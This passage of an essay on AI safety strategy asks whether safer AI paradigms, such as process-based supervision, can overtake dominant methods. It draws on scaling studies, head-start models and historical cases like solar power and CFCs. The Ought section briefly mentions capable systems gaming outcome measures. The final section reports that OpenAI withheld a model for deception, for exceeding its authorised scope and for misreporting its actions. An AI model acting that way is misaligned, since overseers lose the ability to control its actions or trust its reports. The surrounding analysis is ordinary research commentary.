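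*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to separate the two for language models. They measure the gain from a new method by how much more compute the method it replaced needs to reach the same performance, and they allow that gain to differ between small and large models.

An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, Gundlach's team found that the post-LSTM improvements it tested together raised efficiency less than tenfold. The total was still below a hundredfold when the team included published estimates for improvements it hadn't tested.

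Much larger gains appear only when the researchers extend their curves to about $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, the 2023 training budget implied by the trend among notable models. At that scale, most of the gain comes from the roughly 350-fold advantage of early transformers over LSTMs. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6. With only $10^{16}$ operations, the same decade of ideas may have given a gain of about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give over ten years.

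Epoch AI objects that this means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, and that the experiments leave out improvements in data. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tests the second point by combining each year's open training recipe, from 2019 to 2025, with each year's best-known public text dataset. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The two improvements were largely independent, so a safer architecture that learns from text could probably use most of the work on data. But all the recipes were for transformers, and nobody has tested this on a very different design.

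Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work made large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A new method would lack that engineering, and small experiments wouldn't reveal what was missing.

A safer method that looks mediocre in small experiments may have an advantage that appears only at scale, as the transformer's mostly did, or a weakness that small experiments don't reveal. Even specialists misjudged how to scale transformers. Kaplan's team recommended putting most additional computation into larger models, but two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. According to Gundlach's team, the two recipes were about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's team had tested, and their efficiency diverged only at larger scales.

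A method's performance also depends on how well it has been tuned. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple training procedure, was inherently worse for transformers than Adam, the usual one. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that nearly closed the gap by finding the right settings. They add that the field took many years to learn how to scale transformers, and that other architectures might need similar effort. This is the best evidence here that the order of development matters, because a new method tried in a handful of experiments is compared with one that thousands of people have tuned.

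Proper testing is expensive, but large companies could afford some of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. With a small share of that experimental computation, a company could test an unusual method far more extensively than an independent group can.

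Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because developers were scaling up. If the supply of computation had been fixed, researchers would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked. If they are right, today's methods partly reflect what people have looked for, and few have looked for methods that are easy to check.

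### Ought on process and outcomes

In 2022 the research organisation Ought described two competing ways of training AI. In a process-based system, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise each step. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts the whole system together to improve the final result. To find out whether iron supplements are good for someone, a process-based system might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. An outcome-based system might be a single network that learns to give answers users rate highly.

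Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives two reasons for preferring the first kind. Some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, provide no outcomes to train on. And a capable system trying to score well on an outcome measure may game it.

Ought argued that both approaches are attractors, meaning that developers find it hard to leave either one once they have built on it. Developers are drawn towards outcomes because they can measure the overall performance of a system made of meaningful steps, then adjust all the steps together to improve the score. This nearly always works, but the steps gradually lose their separate meanings.

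The pull towards process-based systems is less obvious. Ought imagined an advanced system in which one part proposes changes and another evaluates them. The evaluator would reject a change that improved the results but made some component's role less clear. Ought conceded that this works only within individual systems, and only if components with a definite role can be distinguished fairly clearly from those without one.

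Ought also conceded that the history of machine learning is "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". In vision and language, end-to-end networks had replaced structured systems, and nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive. This lesson differs slightly from Sutton's, since a process-based system can also use more computation, for instance by dividing a task into more steps or working out the steps itself. But both lessons count against structures that people design and fix in advance.

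However, Ought thought the result was partly because OpenAI and DeepMind had better software for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and because their researchers tended to prefer outcomes "even in cases where they work worse". If so, outcome-based methods had a head start that was partly unrelated to how well they worked.

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov, replying to Ought, asked why anyone would install an evaluator that rejects improvements. He argued that the people maintaining such a system would be under strong pressure to train it end to end for the result they wanted. His objection seems right, because Ought's evaluator would protect a process-based system only if its owners already cared more about clear roles than about performance, and Ought's argument was supposed to explain that preference.

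Vendrov suggested a more commercial way for process-based systems to win. To control a robot arm, a company could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could combine a general vision network with a general action network that shares its description of objects. If a separate end-to-end network costs 10 units to train for each robot, and the shared networks cost 30 units once plus 2 for each robot, the shared networks are cheaper overall for four or more robots. A company could then choose them to save money, even if it didn't value safety.

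Vendrov noted that this works best when training costs more than running the system. Leading language models no longer fit that condition well. Patel and Han report that developers train them on up to 100 times as much text as would be most efficient for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Developers this concerned with running costs may not accept a chain of general-purpose modules where one specialised network would do. Reusable modules also aren't necessarily readable. Companies build many products on a few shared language models, but end-to-end training shapes the inside of each model.

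Since 2022, outcome-based training has gained ground on tasks where people can check answers automatically. Tang's team trained models to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, and their largest model didn't need the hand-designed reward for clear steps. Ought's case for process-based systems was always stronger for tasks where outcomes are slow or impossible to measure, and it is less clear which approach will prevail there. Ought expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, provided these were good enough by then. Demski similarly argues for having an alternative ready.

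### Choosing which path to boost

Some paths to powerful AI may be safer than others and nearly as competitive. Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI safety, argued in *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?* that developers should give these paths a head start, especially by publishing research that advances them and holding back research that advances the rest. The candidates included process-based systems, networks without recurrence, and agents built around language models. Stein-Perlman rejected one attractive candidate, copying a human brain in software, because it is very unlikely to arrive before other powerful AI.

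Selective publishing takes fewer resources than building a rival to the leading method, and it could attract researchers who don't care about safety to the safer method. Stein-Perlman recalled an argument that people should hurry to get the safer path ahead, because others would then switch to it for their own reasons. But researchers have to judge which path is safer before anyone has gone far along it, and they can't take back what they've published if they turn out to be wrong.

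Agents are an example. Stein-Perlman quoted Paul Christiano's guess that, for a given level of capability, better agents built from smaller language models would make the world safer, because oversight would be easier and developers would gain less from training on outcomes. Developers have since built much better agents, mostly for commercial reasons. But they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, often with rewards for outcomes, so agents advanced without one of the features that had made this path look safer.

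### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do enough research to affect which methods people can explore. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

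This should help neglected methods in one way, because they usually have few experts and little software, and AI agents can supply some of the missing expertise and code. Hooker estimated in the 2026 talk that fewer than 5,000 people know how to train leading models at scale, and that they mostly learn from one another. Hooker's company, Adaption, has built a system that chooses data and training settings automatically, and Hooker reports that it did better than the company's own researchers across several architectures. The system searches more widely and changes many settings at once, while people tend to know a few kinds of model well and change one setting at a time. But it searched only among training recipes for known kinds of model, so the result doesn't show that AI can invent a new paradigm.

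A test by the evaluation group METR also gives indirect evidence for this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while people continued to find more. The data on the agents' progress come from a single run. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the result to mean that agents quickly use up the easy improvements. If so, agents might help a neglected method more than they helped NanoGPT, because nobody has found its easy improvements yet.

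But the leading method has advantages here too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new architectures, where checking takes more. So the first gains will tend to go to models that companies already use. Some of these gains are limited. If two necessary processes each take half of the computation, eliminating the computation for one only doubles the overall efficiency. Companies might then look to new architectures for further progress, but they could spend years improving the old one first.

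Cheaper labour doesn't make large experiments cheap. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were around a third of the cost of training models. If the cost of testing a method splits the same way and AI did all the human work for free, the same budget would pay for only 1.5 times as many tests. Small tests of unusual methods should become much cheaper because they involve more labour and less computation, but the large tests needed to show whether a method's advantage lasts at scale should remain expensive.

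The leading method could still get further ahead of its rivals if AI research started to accelerate without additional people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each point that models gain on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The rise has been about 9% per point, even using Anthropic engineers' own estimate of how much Claude helps them, which is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues stress that these figures are very rough and that the effect is getting stronger. For now, AI makes it easier to try both the leading method and its rivals, and whoever controls the computation decides which of them to test at large scale.

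### How long a head start lasts

A simple model helps to separate a lasting head start from a mere delay. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration has research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both tripling every year. So suppose that a method's efficiency is proportional to all the work people have put into it. A challenger would be $q$ times as efficient as the leading method if both had received the same amount of work, and it gets a constant share $s$ of all new work. As work accumulates, the ratio of work on the challenger to work on the leader approaches $s/(1-s)$. The challenger eventually overtakes if

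$$q\,\frac{s}{1-s} > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

The challenger needs more than half of the new work if the two methods are equally good, and more than a quarter if it is three times as good. A safer method with a compute penalty of 2.7 would need about 73%, far more than safety researchers could supply themselves.

Transformers were in a much stronger position against LSTMs. Gundlach's team estimates that a modern transformer is about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 computing budgets, although this figure includes some later improvements. By that estimate, transformers needed little more than 1% of the new work. They overtook LSTMs within a few years, despite the LSTMs' long head start.

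So when two methods are about equally good, a head start can last indefinitely, as long as most researchers work on whichever is ahead. But if the trailing method's advantage grows with scale, $q$ keeps rising and the share of researchers the method needs keeps falling, until even a small group can close the gap. In that case, the head start only delays the better method. The model is crude, and it exaggerates the effect of a head start when work on data, chips or software helps both methods.

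The model also shows why early work by safety researchers is not enough on its own. If total effort triples every year, all work done so far will be a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. So an early lead for a safer method has to attract other people's work soon, which is most likely while rival methods still perform similarly and companies haven't yet committed their chips and software to one of them.

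A temporary lead could be enough for safety if the safer method is ahead when people build the first AI systems capable of transforming society. Ought thought that process-based systems, for example, would only need to be the main kind in use around that time. Neural networks eventually overcame a delay of decades, but a safer method that is only a few years late could miss this period.

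## Cases of deliberately favouring a safer technology

People have sometimes replaced a harmful technology with a safer one, and those cases test the premise that competition determines which technology wins, regardless of what people prefer. Gietelink Oldenziel, who distrusts plans to favour a safer technology, asked for an example of a society deliberately developing a less competitive alternative to an existing technology and then switching to it. He required the old technology to have harmed the public, not just its users, and the new one to work on a different principle.

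Other participants gave as examples stable explosives, medicines with fewer side effects, and the replacement of leaded petrol and of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. Gietelink Oldenziel thought solar power was the best candidate but doubted that it qualified.

### When the buyer bears the risk

Early industrial chemists knew only one or two ways to make explosives, so armies used unstable ones and accepted that these would kill some of their own soldiers. Later chemists had many kinds to choose from, and some were both stable and powerful. Medicines improved in much the same way. The participant who gave these examples expected the same of AI, because with dozens of ways to build AGI, people should find one that produces a system just as intelligent, with goals they can specify precisely.

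These examples don't meet Gietelink Oldenziel's conditions, because an unstable explosive mostly endangers the people who use it. Nielsen (2024) argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that markets supply safety well when the harm to customers is immediate and obvious. The first commercial jet airliner, the Comet, never really recovered from three crashes in its first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread across people who didn't buy the product.

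Plastic billiard balls don't meet the conditions either. Saving elephants was part of the reason for developing them, but they replaced ivory ones because they were cheaper.

### How solar power became cheap

Engineers at Bell Labs built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Cells were so expensive that satellites were among the few things worth powering with them. After the oil crises of the 1970s, governments paid for research, largely to reduce dependence on imported oil. From 2000 Germany guaranteed solar panel owners a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years. Other countries introduced similar guarantees, and Chinese manufacturers built large factories to meet the demand.

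The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time cumulative production has doubled. A common formula for this pattern is

$$c(x) = c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is the cost per panel, $x$ is the number of panels ever made, and $c_0$ and $x_0$ are the values at the start. A 20% fall per doubling means that $\beta$ is about 0.32. To reach a competitor's price $p$, manufacturers must increase cumulative production by a factor of $(c_0/p)^{1/\beta}$. If panels cost twice as much as the competition, that factor is about 9, and if they cost four times as much, it is about 74. Few customers would buy all those panels at a loss, so a government that guarantees a price is paying for the period before the technology can compete.

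But the curve doesn't prove that production caused the fall in cost. When production grows exponentially, a cost that dropped by a fixed percentage every year for unrelated reasons would produce the same curve. Gietelink Oldenziel suspected that subsidies had little effect compared with general technological progress, and wanted proof that they had done more.

*Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) provides better evidence. It breaks the cost of a solar panel down into factors such as efficiency, and calculates how much each contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Public and private research together contributed most, and after 2001 economies of scale became nearly as important. The paper concludes that policies to expand the market played a key role, mainly by encouraging private research and larger factories.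 This makes it hard to believe that policy had only a small effect. However, the paper does not measure what would have happened without policy, since companies would have done some of the research anyway.

Guaranteed prices still affect when developers install solar panels. The International Energy Agency reports in its *Global Energy Review 2026* that China replaced long-term fixed prices with competitive auctions in June 2025. Developers rushed to install panels before the change and slowed down afterwards, but China still added 13% more solar capacity in 2025 than in 2024.

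In some places solar power now spreads mostly because it is cheap. In Pakistan, solar's share of electricity rose from 3% to 22% in four years, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Ember, a think tank that promotes clean energy, attributes the worldwide growth of renewables more to economics and security than to government mandates.

Solar power is therefore starting to win on price, as plastic billiard balls did, but governments spent decades helping to bring solar's price down. Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts deliberate policy with market forces, but in this case policy changed which technology the market favoured.

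### Solar's share of electricity and of energy

Gietelink Oldenziel also argued that solar had made little difference, since it supplied only about 2% of the world's energy. Another participant replied that renewables had reached about 40% in the European Union, but that figure was for electricity alone and included wind and hydropower.

By 2025 solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) puts the amount at 2,778 terawatt-hours, or 10 exajoules. The world's total energy supply was just over 600 exajoules, so solar provided about 1.7% of it.

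The second figure understates how useful solar is, because it compares the electricity from panels with all the heat in coal, oil and gas. Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that about two-thirds of the world's primary energy is lost before it does anything useful. Power stations that turn 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity would have needed 25 exajoules of fuel to match solar's output, or about 4% of the world's primary energy.

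| Measure for 2025 | Solar's share |
|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 8.7% |
| Total energy supply, counting the electricity from panels | 1.7% |
| Total energy supply, counting the fuel a power station would need | about 4% |
| Growth in electricity demand | 75% |
| Growth in total energy supply | over 25% |

The last figure comes from the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Solar generation has been doubling about every three years, and two more doublings would bring it to about a third of the electricity generated today.

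So Gietelink Oldenziel's 2% was about right, but a poor guide to where solar was heading. His claim that solar had not yet solved climate change is better supported. Fossil fuels still provided 86% of total energy in 2025, and carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose by 1.1%. Public support made a safer technology competitive long before the technology could remove the harm, and a safer AI paradigm might not have that much time.

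### A ban with substitutes available

Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs as a safer replacement for ammonia, which is toxic, and Nielsen cites the switch as a case of the market reducing risk. But CFCs damage the ozone layer, which the market gave refrigerator buyers no reason to protect. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, and they later agreed to phase out CFCs almost completely.

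DuPont, the largest CFC producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed once limits looked probable. The prospect of substitutes also made a ban easier for governments to accept, because people would still have refrigerators. This supports Demski's case for having an alternative ready, and suggests that the prospect of regulation can lead companies to develop one.

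However, many of the substitutes were closely related chemicals that did the same job in similar machines. Unleaded petrol also burns in much the same kind of engine. By Gietelink Oldenziel's conditions, neither is based on a different principle, and both look more like adapting than steering. Even so, leaded petrol, which went on sale in the 1920s, was still sold for cars in one country until 2021.

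People also misjudged what was safe. CFCs replaced toxic refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer. HFCs, one group of substitutes, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. Nielsen finds a similar problem in a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers. Researchers who choose an AI paradigm they think is safer, before anyone has built it at scale, could easily make a similar mistake.

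### How far AI resembles these cases

Solar power took about 70 years to get from the first practical cell to 8.7% of electricity. A safer AI paradigm wouldn't necessarily need decades, because work on AI accumulates much faster, but its rival would also be improving. Coal power hasn't become steadily cheaper the way solar has, so solar could catch up while receiving only a modest share of the world's energy research. In the simple model of head starts, a safer AI method with a compute penalty of 2.7 would need about 73% of all new work to catch up.

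One participant in the original discussion thought AI had an advantage here, because people know roughly what an experiment of a given size costs and only have to raise the money. That is true of a single training run, but the total cost of making a new paradigm competitive depends on how many rounds of improvement it needs, and nobody knows that in advance. Solar also had buyers, such as satellite operators, who were willing to pay a high price for an immature product. A safer AI method would need similar customers, perhaps banks or hospitals that have to explain their decisions.

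Customers can see some of the harm AI causes. A company will notice if an agent deletes the wrong files, and may switch to a competitor. On Nielsen's account, competition should reduce such failures. It would do much less about a model that behaves well for every customer but later puts everyone at risk. Scientists could measure the damage from CFCs, and the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica was strong evidence for action. Researchers have no comparable way to measure how close an AI system is to causing a catastrophe.

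Bostrom thought that imperfect enforcement might be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does only a little damage, but not for a technology where a single breach could be fatal. One participant made the same point about AGI, calling it a trapdoor. Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of partial bans, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

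Who is right depends on how dangerous each project is. If $n$ developers each have an independent probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose there are ten developers and half of them switch to a perfectly safe paradigm. If the risk $p$ from each unsafe project is 2%, the total risk falls from 18% to 10%, so partial adoption helps nearly as much as it did for CFCs. If $p$ is 50%, the total risk falls only from 99.9% to 97%. People who think unsafe AI will almost certainly go wrong therefore have reason to think that steering a few companies is useless, while people who think each project is only slightly dangerous should value every company that switches.

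Being ahead is also a greater advantage in AI, because a developer with the best model can use it to do research on the next one. A country that used expensive solar power lost some money, but its neighbours couldn't use their cheap coal power to quickly invent better power stations. This is the most important difference for the premise about competition, because it could turn a small sacrifice for safety into a permanent disadvantage.

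Still, a technology's competitiveness depends partly on public opinion and regulation. Nielsen thinks public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them, despite their large commercial potential. Voters and regulators could make an unsafe AI paradigm more expensive in the same way, but they would have to do so in every country with a leading developer.

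### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, on grounds of safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions.

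Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the level the company calls critical.

The wait after the September decision was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due. If effective computation grows fiftyfold a year, a method that needed about 1.2 to 1.7 times as much compute would cause the same delay. OpenAI might have accepted a longer delay, but it still had GPT-6 Astra on sale, which made waiting easier.

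The decision is evidence against the crudest version of the premise about competition, in which a company releases whatever it has as soon as it can. It is weaker evidence that a company will put public safety ahead of profit. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

The decision also kept OpenAI within the same paradigm. OpenAI had improved the alignment of GPT-6 Astra by changing the mix of its training data and the way it graded answers in reinforcement learning, both of which are ways of adapting. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-6.1 then did worse on two of OpenAI's tests, the company moved on to another Astra model, which *Introducing GPT-6.2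 Astra and Sol* presents as more capable and more efficient. To change paradigm, the company would have needed a different kind of system that was already good enough to sell.
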